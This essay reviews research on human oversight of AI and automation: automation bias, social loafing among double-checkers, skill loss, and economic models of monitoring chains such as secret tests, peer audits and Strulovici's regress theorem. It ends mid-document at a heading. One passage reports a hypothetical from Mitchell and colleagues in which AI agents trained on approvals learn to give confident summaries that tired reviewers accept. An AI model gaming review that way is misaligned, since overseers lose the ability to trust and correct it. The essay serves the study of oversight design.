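A second reviewer may miss an error because they check less when somebody else is checking too, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Or both reviewers may look carefully and still miss the same error, because it is hard to see or because the same software misled them. Asking reviewers to try harder can only help with social loafing.

Software can easily mislead one person. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted instruments the students knew to be accurate, and the students using it followed an average of 3.92. Yet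 students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (89 against 84), because the aid was usually right. Automation bias is a difficult problem in general because relying on the software causes these errors but helps most of the time.

In a later, similar study, *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation failed to indicate and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. Perhaps it is easier to learn to doubt an instruction than to notice that one is missing. The study didn't measure how much each person checked, so we can't tell whether crews did no better because of social loafing or because the same aid misled both members.

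In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant, where one of their three tasks was to check an automatic system's diagnoses against the raw data. Half believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average and people with a partner checked 85. When the researchers combined the partners' work, each pair had covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone.

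Pairs covered fewer diagnoses than they could have because each partner checked less than people working alone did. Two people who each checked 78% of diagnoses, as those working alone did, would together cover about 137 if they chose independently. At the partners' rate of 59%, two people choosing independently would cover about 119. The real pairs covered slightly more than 119, so they didn't check the same diagnoses more often than chance would predict.

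The automation in that experiment never failed, so the figures show how often people checked it, not how many errors they caught. Cymek's later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. When they expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as people working alone, so the pair did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found that expecting feedback reduced the loafing. This is fairly good evidence that the second person hadn't helped because people were making less effort, since expecting feedback wouldn't help them find faults they were unable to see.

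Accountability may affect professionals differently from students. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots used to highly automated cockpits fly airline-style scenarios, making some of them formally accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not been there, so a reviewer who tells a supervisor that they checked may be sincere but wrong.

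### A second check after the first

In most oversight chains, people work one after the other, and the upper reviewer may or may not see the lower one's decision. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested both arrangements with images that imitate mammograms. Participants searched for the letter E hidden in visual noise while ignoring the letter F. Only one image in ten contained a target, because inspectors of real scans and luggage also rarely find anything.

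In the first experiment, the second inspector saw nothing of the first one's work, and inspectors showed no sign of loafing in either position. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, one of the clearest cases of a second check catching what the first one missed. If the two inspectors' misses had been independent, a pair would have found about 73%, based on their separate results, so they shared very few errors beyond what chance produces. Pairs also raised more false alarms than people working alone, 3.0 against 1.6 over 320 images. However, participants only believed they had a partner, and Cymek combined their results into pairs afterwards.

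Two reviewers' errors are also unusually likely to be independent when the task is finding letters in noise. People miss a particular E mostly because their attention lapses, and two people's lapses rarely coincide. A second check would help far less if the reviewers shared a blind spot.

In the second experiment, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from the first inspector but were actually made by a script. The script marked every target correctly for three-quarters of the session, then missed all nine in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. On average, they found 3.05 of the nine missed targets, slightly fewer than the 3.21 found by people working alone. Seeing a nearly perfect first check therefore did not measurably reduce detection, although groups of about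 20 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. It did make second inspectors more reluctant to mark anything, and they averaged 0.4 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews found more loafing when people saw a reliable first answer. In a 1997 study of document checking, the second person spent less time and missed more errors when following a highly reliable colleague, but not when following a less reliable one. In a 2022 simulation of chemical production, where participants did two other tasks at the same time, second checkers cut their checking substantially only if they saw a reliable partner's ratings. Pairs still found more defects than individuals, whether or not the second checker saw those ratings.

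Whether to hide the first answer therefore seems to matter most when reviewers are busy and the first reviewer is usually right, both common conditions in content moderation. A second reviewer with other duties can sensibly spend less time on a reliable colleague's work, but may then miss the rare mistakes that the second review is meant to catch.

#### Medicines, mammograms and circuit boards

Hospitals often ask two nurses to work out a dose separately. In interview studies that Cymek cites, people who do this work report that each person may feel less responsible, that staff may skip the second check under time pressure, and that a junior may defer to a senior. These accounts explain how a double check could fail, but they don't measure how many wrong doses it stops, so they can't show whether hospitals would be better off without it.

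Mammogram studies do measure how many cancers are found, and their results are mixed. Some found a small advantage for two radiologists over one, another found no difference, and another found that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. In one Dutch study, second readers who didn't know the first reader's result found marginally more cancers than those who did, but also raised slightly more false alarms.

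People may also keep looking for errors but notice fewer of them. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot marked 91 of 96 defects correctly and missed five near the end. Students who checked boards after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

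Both groups searched almost all of each board, took their time and reported high effort. The researchers suggest that those working with the robot moved the mouse as thoroughly as the others but paid less attention to what it uncovered. If so, an organisation that monitors review time would not detect the problem. Still, the human check caught two-thirds of the defects the robot had missed, whereas a robot working alone would have let all five through.

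#### Reviewers who work differently

A second reviewer who uses different methods can add more than one who repeats the first reviewer's approach. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI and human reviewers examined the same data analyses and mostly found different problems. Their findings overlapped on under 40% of the weaknesses that people had confirmed. The AI reviewers ran the source code, which human reviewers typically don't do. They could tell whether an analyst had calculated a result correctly but not whether the interpretation made scientific sense. The human reviewers judged the interpretation but missed the faulty code.

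Low overlap is only useful if the additional findings are real, since two reviewers who invent problems at random will also overlap very little. The study supports the AI's value as a supplement, because it reports that the AI made useful findings that people had consistently missed. But it only compares the AI's reviews with people's, and doesn't show that a manager reading both would know which findings to believe.

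### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing an answer distorts reviewers' judgement, they could commit to their own view first. Researchers call this a form of *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people think before they can agree. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

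Participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% on the next three sets of ten. In the last set, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before judging. The other half judged first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

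Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's ended up right on 52% of recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that a gap of that size between two groups of 24 could well be due to chance. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that judging first did not help here, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

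Participants' accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not decline significantly across the blocks, so they could still classify the sounds. Revising their answers led them astray in the last block, where every AI answer was false and anyone who switched to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Their confidence in their first answers fell even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted a system with a reported accuracy of 96%.

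Judging first therefore provides an independent check only if the hospital keeps the first answers and compares them with the AI's. That comparison would also have shown a sudden rise in disagreements to investigate, which a hospital that kept only the final answers would have missed. This matters more because few participants noticed the malfunction. Only 12.5% mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked directly whether the system had changed.

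From the second block onwards, participants caught some of the failing AI's errors and did better than the AI alone, but they did worse than they would have done without the AI. In the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time, their involvement lowered accuracy by about nine points.

That first block shows that people also reject good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the same thing among professional radiologists, although automation bias would suggest the opposite. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, whereas more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

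It is easy to mistake an AI's agreement for independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist suspects a tumour because of a faint shadow, and an AI then flags the same scan. If the AI reacted to that shadow, its answer adds little, but the radiologist may feel that two independent judgments agree. People can thus underrate an AI in general and still be too reassured when it agrees with them, so a general claim that people trust machines too much or too little doesn't describe the evidence well.

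### People checking people who check AI

In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. Most experiments since then have had more encouraging results, with people catching a fair share of the errors, but they have not shown that layered oversight works.

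| Experiment | Whose answer came first | Did the second person see it? | What the second person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | An invented score, labelled as an AI's or a colleague's | Yes | Removed about half of a harsh error |
| Cymek, first experiment | Another participant's | No | Raised targets found from 40% to 71% |
| Cymek, second experiment | Invented marks, presented as a colleague's | Yes | Found a third of the missed targets |
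| Cymek and colleagues | Invented marks, presented as a robot's | Yes | Found two-thirds of the missed defects |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Invented AI diagnoses | Yes, before or after judging | Right 58% of the time when the AI was always wrong |

The last column mixes different tasks and measures, so it can't rank the arrangements. The second column is more useful because it shows that in none of these experiments did one person judge an AI's output and a second person then check that judgement. Where two people monitored automation, they worked in parallel and neither reviewed the other. Estimating how well a supervisor corrects a moderator who has just approved a model's decision therefore means combining a study of people checking machines with a study of people checking people, and assuming that joining the two steps introduces no new effects.

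When a colleague agrees with an AI, a supervisor sees what looks like two judgements, but it is evidence of only one if the colleague accepted the AI's answer without checking it. The radiologists' mistake about independence suggests that supervisors would often be fooled. But they might instead check more carefully, knowing that colleagues tend to follow the AI. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, although the value of the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches depends on the answer.

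The first link is not well studied in real workplaces either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that research on overseeing AI is either largely conceptual or narrowly focused on controlled studies, which mostly use artificial verification tasks. An experimenter who uses letters hidden in noise or prepared heart sounds has the advantage of knowing the right answer, which may not be possible in disputed cases.

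### Do reviewers lose the skills they need?

Most of these experiments took participants about an hour, whereas a moderator may review AI decisions for years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people get worse at oversight the longer they do it, or in their words that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI *agents*, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, such as editing files or making payments.

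The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared to step in when the machine fails. Agents add to this problem by producing plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and by asking for approval so often that people begin to approve without looking. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept. Training would then reward work that discourages review, and would do so more strongly as reviewing got worse.

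Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and present no new data. They draw on developers' accounts of their own boredom, research into older forms of automation, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these sources measures a reviewer's error rate before and after a year of reviewing agents. The training loop is plausible, but they describe it as a potential one.

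Better evidence for the loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. The study was observational, so another change at those centres may have caused the drop. The doctors had also used AI while doing the whole examination, and reviewing finished work might preserve skills better or worse.

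One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned not to believe everything a search engine returned. Mitchell and colleagues reply that with a search engine the user evaluates a document, while with an agent the user must approve actions in the middle of a plan and keep track of that plan. This does make agents harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that practice won't help. The chemical plant experiment provides weak and mixed evidence. Over 48 minutes, people working alone gradually checked slightly more, while people with a partner gradually checked slightly less.

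Whether reviewers keep their skills probably depends largely on what they do while reviewing. Someone who works out an answer before looking at the AI's practices the task with every case, while someone who clicks "approve" on a summary gets almost no practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view first, but this step did not improve accuracy in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment three months later. It might still be worth the time if it helps people maintain their skills. Schlicker and colleagues raise that possibility, but their experiment was far too short to test it.

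A loss of skill would weaken both layers of review, because organisations often promote upper reviewers from the layer below, as labelling projects do with their raters. Today's upper reviewers learned the work by doing it, before software took over most cases. If their successors have only ever approved a model's decisions, the upper layer will eventually have the same gaps as the lower one. No study has followed a review team long enough to see whether that happens.

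## Who checks the last checker?

An organisation that doubts its upper reviewers can appoint someone to check them. The new overseers may have the same faults and need overseers of their own, and so on without end, which is called an *infinite regress*. The Roman poet Juvenal described this problem when he wrote about husbands who could not trust the guards they set over their wives. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) contrasts Juvenal with Plato, in whose *Republic* a character finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The supply of guards is finite, and each guard can watch only a limited number of others.

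Economists who study the regress mostly ask how to stop monitors from shirking, lying or taking bribes. Even if that problem were solved, honest errors could still get through a chain of trustworthy monitors.

### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz suggests arranging the guards in a circle instead of a chain. Guard 1 protects a treasure, guard 2 supervises guard 1, guard 3 supervises guard 2, and guard 1 supervises guard 3. Three people are then enough for every guard to be supervised.

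He attaches the condition that watching someone makes them behave honestly, which assumes most of what the circle is supposed to achieve. Guard 1 could steal the treasure and share it with the other two, and nobody outside the circle would be watching. Guard 1 also has power over guard 3, who supervises the guard meant to catch guard 1. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, criticises the circle for this reason and adds that real monitors are rarely monitored by their own targets, even indirectly.

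Besides the circle, Hurwicz relies on *intervenors*, his word for people whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have the power or standing to discourage it in others. He believes that some guardians are intervenors. He also thinks that self-interest can sometimes lead guardians to act against corruption. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame, so they gained more by exposing the scheme than they would have by joining it.

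The lecture also warns against trusting a procedure just because it looks stable on paper. Economists call a situation a *Nash equilibrium* if nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, but they usually consider only the strategies that the rules allow. An honest review might be a reviewer's best permitted option, yet the reviewer could still do better by breaking the rules and signing off on the case without reading it.

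### Secret tests

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010, a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) starts with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

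In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports that the money matches. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

The cost of this scheme depends on how often Ann tests Bob. Suppose he values the effort of counting at $4, and Ann removes money on 10% of nights. If he never counts and always reports a match, he gets paid on 90% of nights. Counting raises his average pay by only a tenth of his wage, so the wage has to exceed $40 to make it worthwhile. Ann can save money by paying slightly over $4.44 for correctly reporting a match and slightly over $40 for correctly reporting a mismatch, which averages about $8 a night. But if she removes money on 1% of nights, the reward for spotting it has to exceed $400.

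Organisations already use such tests. Rahman mentions airport inspectors who see images of bombs superimposed on their screens, and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand them in. Laboratories test raters in a similar way, by mixing planted items into their work.

Ann's contract needs a change before it suits AI oversight. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the theft. This doesn't matter in the restaurant if nobody else steals, but AI systems make real errors, and the organisation doesn't know where they are. The organisation should therefore base rewards only on planted cases, some faulty and some sound. Reviewers will still have a reason to examine every case, provided they can't tell which ones are planted.

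Rahman also has an answer to the regress itself. Suppose Bob finds a shortcut, such as weighing the cash, that leads to the same reports as counting would, whatever Ann and the waiters do. Ann can't detect the shortcut, but she doesn't need to, because it exposes missing money just as well. She only has to deter shirking that would change his reports, and her tests can detect that. A shortcut that works only on planted cases isn't harmless in this way, since it would miss real thefts.

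The scheme still depends on Ann, who could avoid paying Bob's wage by lying about whether she had taken the money. Rahman therefore assumes that she can bind herself to the contract. He also accepts that the tests fail if the person who carries out the planted violation tells the monitor about it. In an AI company, the staff who plant errors may report to managers who look better when reviewers catch every planted error, so someone has to check that the tests are hard enough and stay secret.

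### Peers who audit one another

*Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) describes a group whose members agree on a task and then audit one another in a circle. In the first round, each auditor checks whether a neighbour did the task. In later rounds, each checks whether the neighbour carried out the previous audit. An auditor who finds signs of a failure punishes the neighbour, so members can also be punished for skipping an audit.

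The audits must have no fixed end. If everyone knew which round was the last, nobody would bother to audit in it, so nobody would have a reason to audit in the round before, and so on back to the first. Levine and Modica therefore make it random whether each round is followed by another.

That chance can be small. Suppose an auditor loses 1 point by doing an audit and 20 points if punished, and skipping the audit raises the probability of a bad finding from 5% to 55%. Skipping saves 1 point but lowers the auditor's score by an extra 10 points on average if another round follows. A 10% chance of another round is therefore just enough to make auditing worthwhile. The sequence could in principle go on forever, but each round has a 90% chance of being the last.

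Its main weakness is that the group can call off the audits. Once members have done the task, or failed to do it, auditing can only leave them worse off, so they would all prefer to cancel it. If they can easily agree to do so, nobody will fear an audit in the first place. Levine and Modica conclude that a further agreement has to be hard to reach, and give the extreme example of members smashing their phones after the first meeting. Moderators who share an office and a chat channel could renegotiate with almost no effort.

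Peer discipline also enforces whatever the group wants, which may not be what the public wants. The model describes a *collusive* group, with examples including farm lobbies and criminal gangs. Reviewers with a daily quota could use the same pressure against a colleague who slows everyone down by reading carefully. Punishment can also go wrong in a well-meaning group. Fuster and Meier point out that it may stop helping cooperation if people use it indiscriminately. A later model, *The whip and the Bible* (2021), combines peer monitoring with members who feel worse when they neglect their duty.

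### Strulovici's theorem

Strulovici gives the strongest reason to doubt that rewards and punishments can be enough. In his game, person 0 decides whether to commit a crime. Monitor 1 can investigate at a cost, and if person 0 is guilty, an investigation finds the evidence with probability λ. The game ends if monitor 1 reports finding nothing. If monitor 1 instead accuses person 0, monitor 2 can investigate whether monitor 1 had any evidence. If monitor 2 accuses monitor 1 of inventing the charge, monitor 3 can investigate monitor 2, and so on without limit.

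Each monitor who makes an accusation receives a reward, and the person accused pays a fine. But a monitor who finds real evidence can offer to hide it in exchange for a payment from the guilty neighbour. To rule out such bargains, the rewards and fines must satisfy this condition:

Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αₙ₊₁Pₙ

Rₙ is monitor n's reward for an accusation, Pₙ₋₁ is the fine the accused neighbour would pay, Pₙ is the fine monitor n would pay if accused, and αₙ₊₁ is the probability that the next monitor wrongfully accuses monitor n. The reward for exposing a neighbour must at least cover the neighbour's fine plus the accuser's own expected fine from a wrongful accusation.

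Suppose the neighbour faces a fine of $100, and monitor n has a 10% chance of wrongly having to pay $200. The reward for reporting must then be at least $120 to prevent a bribe. If it is only $90, monitor n expects to gain $70 by reporting, while the neighbour would pay up to $100 to stop it. Any bribe between $70 and $100 leaves both better off.

#### Why the rewards must keep growing

A reward large enough to prevent bribes also tempts monitors to accuse people without investigating. To deter this, the fine for an invented accusation must satisfy a second condition:

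Rₙ ≤ (λβₙ₊₁ + δₙ₊₁)Pₙ

Here βₙ₊₁ is the probability that the next monitor investigates and reports honestly, and δₙ₊₁ is the probability that they accuse someone regardless of the evidence. The bracket is the chance that someone who invents an accusation is accused in return. Because honest investigations sometimes miss the evidence, this chance is below 1, so the fine has to be larger than the reward.

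The first condition then applies to the next monitor, whose reward must be at least as large as that fine. Each reward must therefore exceed the one before. Suppose that at every layer the next monitor investigates honestly half the time and accuses regardless the other half, and that λ is 0.8. The bracket is then 0.9, so a reward of $100 requires a fine of at least $111, and the next reward must be at least as large. After ten layers the reward must be at least $287, and after fifty it must exceed $19,000.

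The rewards can't level off, because nobody would make the effort to investigate if the next monitor almost never investigated honestly. This sets a minimum for β, and therefore for the rate at which rewards grow. It follows, as Strulovici's theorem states, that if rewards have any upper limit, no monitor investigates and reports truthfully in any equilibrium without bribes.

However, the minimum rate of growth can be tiny. If an investigation costs $1, rewards can't exceed $1,000 and λ is 0.8, the proof guarantees growth of only about 0.02% per layer. Growth that slow would not make a company with four layers of review run out of money. Its problem is that nobody checks the fourth layer. If the people there care only about money, they have no reason to investigate honestly, so the third layer has no reason to either, and the same is true of each layer below.

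#### What the theorem assumes

The proof fails unless detection is imperfect, rewards are bounded, monitors have no ethical motives and neighbours can bargain with each other. If investigations always found the evidence, for example, the bracket could equal 1 and rewards could stay the same from layer to layer.

In the main version of the game, monitors are also checked only if they make an accusation. In AI oversight, a reviewer who wrongly reports that everything is fine may do more harm than one who makes a wrongful accusation. Strulovici sketches an extension in which the next monitor can investigate both kinds of report. His result that rewards must grow without limit still holds if the probability of detecting a wrongful accusation and the probability of detecting shirking or a cover-up add up to less than 1. If upper layers detect misconduct well enough that the sum reaches 1, his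 argument no longer shows this.

Strulovici concludes that enforcing institutional rules depends on ethical behaviour. An oversight chain therefore depends partly on its overseers' own values. An organisation can't easily judge these by asking about them, because general values are poor predictors of what people do.

The chain doesn't need everyone to be ethical. Strulovici (2020) shows in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* that one honest person in a later round can give earlier people a reason to tell the truth, because their reports can be compared with that person's. Even a small chance of meeting someone honest may be enough if the rewards and punishments are large. If the chance is 10%, they have to be roughly ten times as large as they would if meeting an honest person were certain.

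People's beliefs about one another also matter. If nobody believes that a later monitor is honest, even that monitor's true findings can't help to discipline anyone else.

### Does the theorem apply to AI oversight?

The 2020 paper presents its impossibility results as a reference point and accepts that people do learn from intermediaries in practice. In AI oversight, the answer depends largely on whether others can re-examine the evidence.

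#### Evidence that others can check

Strulovici's example is a drug test. A laboratory tests an athlete's first blood sample, and if the result is positive, another laboratory tests the second and last sample. Nobody can contradict the second laboratory, so if it cares only about money or publicity, it has no reason to report the truth. The first laboratory knows this and has no reason to be truthful either. Adding samples doesn't solve the problem if each test uses one up and the number of samples has a fixed limit, even one as high as 1,000.

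A mathematical proof is different because any number of people can read it. Strulovici shows that in such cases, suitable rewards can give people a reason to report the truth even if they don't care about it. Each person gains if later findings support their report and loses if later findings contradict it, by an amount that depends on how surprising the report was.

When a chatbot's answer is saved, later reviewers can read exactly the same text as the first. They can also repeat tests of a model, as long as the company keeps the same version and lets others run it. But if the company under review supplies the logs, later reviewers may all study the same misleading selection. If nobody recorded a conversation, reviewers have to rely on someone's memory of it.

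#### Layers with several members

Having several people in a layer can make a cover-up harder. If only one reviewer knows about a serious fault, only that reviewer has to agree to stay silent. If five reviewers know about it, and each would independently agree 80% of the time, all five will agree only 33% of the time. Colleagues with the same manager and bonus are less likely to decide independently. Strulovici also notes that several monitors would have to combine their findings, which is a separate problem.

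He considers having people investigate separately and report at the same time to a central authority, which rewards them if their reports match. But they could agree in advance to report "safe", whatever they find. The authority may also want a particular answer and help them coordinate on it, so someone has to check the authority.

#### Duties and the size of the stakes

The no-collusion condition shows why money alone can't easily secure an honest evaluation of an AI company. Suppose a critical finding would delay a release and cost the company $50 million. A reward would have to be at least $50 million to rule out every bargain between the company and the evaluator, and no audit fee is likely to come close.

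Such a bargain rarely requires bribery. Laux warns of *capture*, in which auditors come to serve the interests of the companies they audit because they hope for repeat business. Evaluators who refuse payment from a company or hold no shares in it have less to gain from pleasing it, but they may still depend on it for access.

Professional duties can discourage misconduct. A doctor who falsifies a record risks prosecution and the loss of a licence, and many doctors would refuse anyway because they think it wrong. Strulovici suggests that oaths matter most where evidence is scarce, which may explain why courts use them and physicists don't. Moderators and AI evaluators generally have no comparable licence to lose. A company can give them a code of conduct, but the code will do little to prevent misconduct that the company itself wants.

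The theorem is therefore most worrying when each layer has one reviewer, the evidence is secret and everyone's career depends on the same employer. It is much less worrying for moderation decisions that several people can read and the user can contest.

### Laux's six principles

Laux's remedy for incompetent or badly motivated overseers draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that, paradoxically, people can trust democratic institutions because democracy builds distrust into them, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux's six principles apply this idea to AI oversight, mainly in public bodies.

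| Principle | What it involves | Expected effect on competence | Expected effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons for using the system, and evidence that its overseers can do their job | Improves it | Improves them |
| Periodical mandates | Limited terms, after which auditors rotate | May reduce it | Improves them |
| Collective decisions | More than one person decides | May improve it | Improves them |
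| Limited competence of institutions | Limits on each body's powers, so that no body controls all oversight | May improve it | Improves them |
| Justiciability and accountability | Complaints, appeals, lawsuits and liability | Improves it | Improves them |
| Transparency | Public information about how oversight works and how well it performs | Improves it | Improves them |

The second and fourth principles apply only to second-degree overseers, such as auditors. Laux expects these effects but did not test the principles in an experiment.

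#### Rotation against expertise

Laux recommends rotating auditors because someone who expects to leave has less reason to please the company. But auditors need time to learn how a system works, so frequent rotation may leave the job to beginners. He proposes combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence.

An invented example shows how the two effects offset each other. Suppose an honest auditor finds 40% of a company's faults in the first year, 60% in the second and 70% in each later year. The probability that the company has captured the auditor is zero in the first year and rises by 10 percentage points each year, and a captured auditor reports nothing.

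| Year in the job | Faults found if honest | Chance of capture | Faults reported on average | Average over the whole term so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 70% | 20% | 56% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% | 49% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 70% | 40% | 42% | 48.2% |

A three-year term is best here, but a four-year term is almost as good. If the risk of capture rose twice as fast, two years would be best. An organisation could also replace part of an audit team each year, so that newcomers learn from colleagues who already know the system, but those colleagues might also pass on their loyalties.

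#### What the other principles would change

Justification would require evidence that oversight works, not just the appointment of a competent person. Laux supports Green's demand for this evidence and adds that different overseers need different skills. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system has to know medicine, while an auditor checking its recommendations for bias may find statistics more useful. Evidence that oversight works is easier to produce for safety than for fairness, because people agree more readily on what counts as an injury than on what counts as a fair decision.

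Collective decisions protect against a corrupt individual, which is one reason for having a jury of twelve. Laux criticizes a draft of the AI Act for not explaining why two people should confirm a biometric match. He argues that if the aim was better judgement, the rule should add a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain much from combining their opinions. That is a fair objection to a vote between two people, but not to a rule that lets either of them block a match.

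Limits on an institution's powers address the risk that one expert body will take over all oversight. The better that body shows its technical expertise, the more others may defer to it. Laux would like several second-degree bodies with similar expertise to check one another, and thinks competition between them could help. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors may compete by being lenient.

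Liability rules can also leave a gap. According to Laux, the European Commission's 2022 draft of an AI liability directive appeared not to apply if a human overseer came between the AI's output and the damage. Under such a rule, a company could reduce its legal risk by adding a person who checks almost nothing. Laux wants the public to know whether human involvement is real, whether overseers use AI themselves and how they perform in tests. This would make token oversight harder to hide.

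Designing institutions around distrust is compatible with Strulovici's point that monitors are more useful when others believe they are honest, if the safeguards give people good reasons for that belief. For example, publishing an auditor's test results could increase trust in a good auditor, while a safeguard that merely suggests that all auditors are corrupt could reduce it.

### Where a chain can end

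#### Courts

A court can end a chain because the law makes its final judgment binding, whether or not the judgment is right. Courts also make private bargains harder than in Strulovici's game, because the two sides have opposing interests, both can challenge the evidence, and judges usually give their reasons in public. A ruling can affect many later decisions, as the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores did.

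But courts, like appeal bodies, see only the disputes that someone brings to them. Laux links access to courts with the duty to explain decisions, because people need to know how overseers were supposed to act before they can show that the overseers failed to do so. Judges also have to rely on experts to understand a complex AI system. Jurors have less of a stake in the institution under review, but Strulovici points out that using a jury exchanges expertise for representativeness. A jury is better suited to questions that need little specialist knowledge, such as whether a post threatens someone, than to assessing a model's hidden capabilities.

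#### Publication

Publication lets anyone who wants to look check the work, instead of leaving that to one last checker. A company may be able to bargain with an evaluator but not with every reader, and a rival or critic may gain by finding a mistake.

This works only if readers can see enough of the evidence to repeat the check. If a report leaves out the data behind its conclusions, readers still have to trust its writers. Redactions have that effect even when the company has a good reason for them. A second evaluator with access to the same confidential material can help, but then readers have to trust both evaluators. Laux adds that ordinary people must be able to understand what an institution publishes.

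#### Public accountability

Hurwicz puts voters at the top of the chain of oversight. If officials fail to control a corrupt agency, voters can remove them, which gives their successors a reason to do better. Voters don't need another guardian above them because they suffer when the guardians fail, so they are a more natural place to end the chain than another paid inspector.

Voters' control over a private AI company is less direct. They can elect politicians who pass laws and fund regulators, but they can't dismiss the company's safety team, and AI is only one of many issues in an election. They also learn about most failures from officials, journalists and experts. In Strulovici's account, citizens who believe all of these people are unethical can reasonably ignore their reports when nobody can recheck the evidence. Elections can therefore settle who has the final say, but voters need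 honest sources to know when to use it.

Public accountability works best when people can see the harm for themselves. In 2020, students in England could see when Ofqual's algorithm had given them a lower grade than they expected. After public protests, the government abandoned the algorithm's results within days. Someone who uses a chatbot has no similar way to see whether anyone carefully reviewed its safety tests.

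## What makes a chain of human reviewers more reliable?

An organisation can improve its reviewers even without a perfect overseer at the top, but the right remedy depends on the fault. Asking a reviewer the same question twice helps if their judgment wavers, but a reviewer with a blind spot will mostly repeat the mistake. Researchers have usually tested these remedies on one reviewer or one panel, so their effect on a whole chain is mostly inferred.

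### Repeating and rewording cases

Giving a reviewer the same case more than once shows whether they judge it consistently. If a moderator judges 200 posts a day and 5% of them are repeats, the organisation collects 100 repeats in ten days. If the moderator's self-consistency is 80%, that is enough to estimate it to within about 8 percentage points. The repeats take up 5% of the moderator's time and have to be far enough apart that the moderator doesn't remember the earlier judgments.

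Rewording a case tests whether phrasing affects a reviewer's verdict, but it may also change the case itself. An organisation should therefore try both versions on a group before using them to assess one person. If the group's average differs a lot between the versions, as it did for the two reactor prompts in PluriHarms, the cases may not be equivalent.

When these tests reveal a problem, the usual fix is to collect more judgements. A second person generally adds more than a second attempt by the first, because averaging across people evens out their lasting quirks as well as their passing moods.

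### Planting cases with known answers

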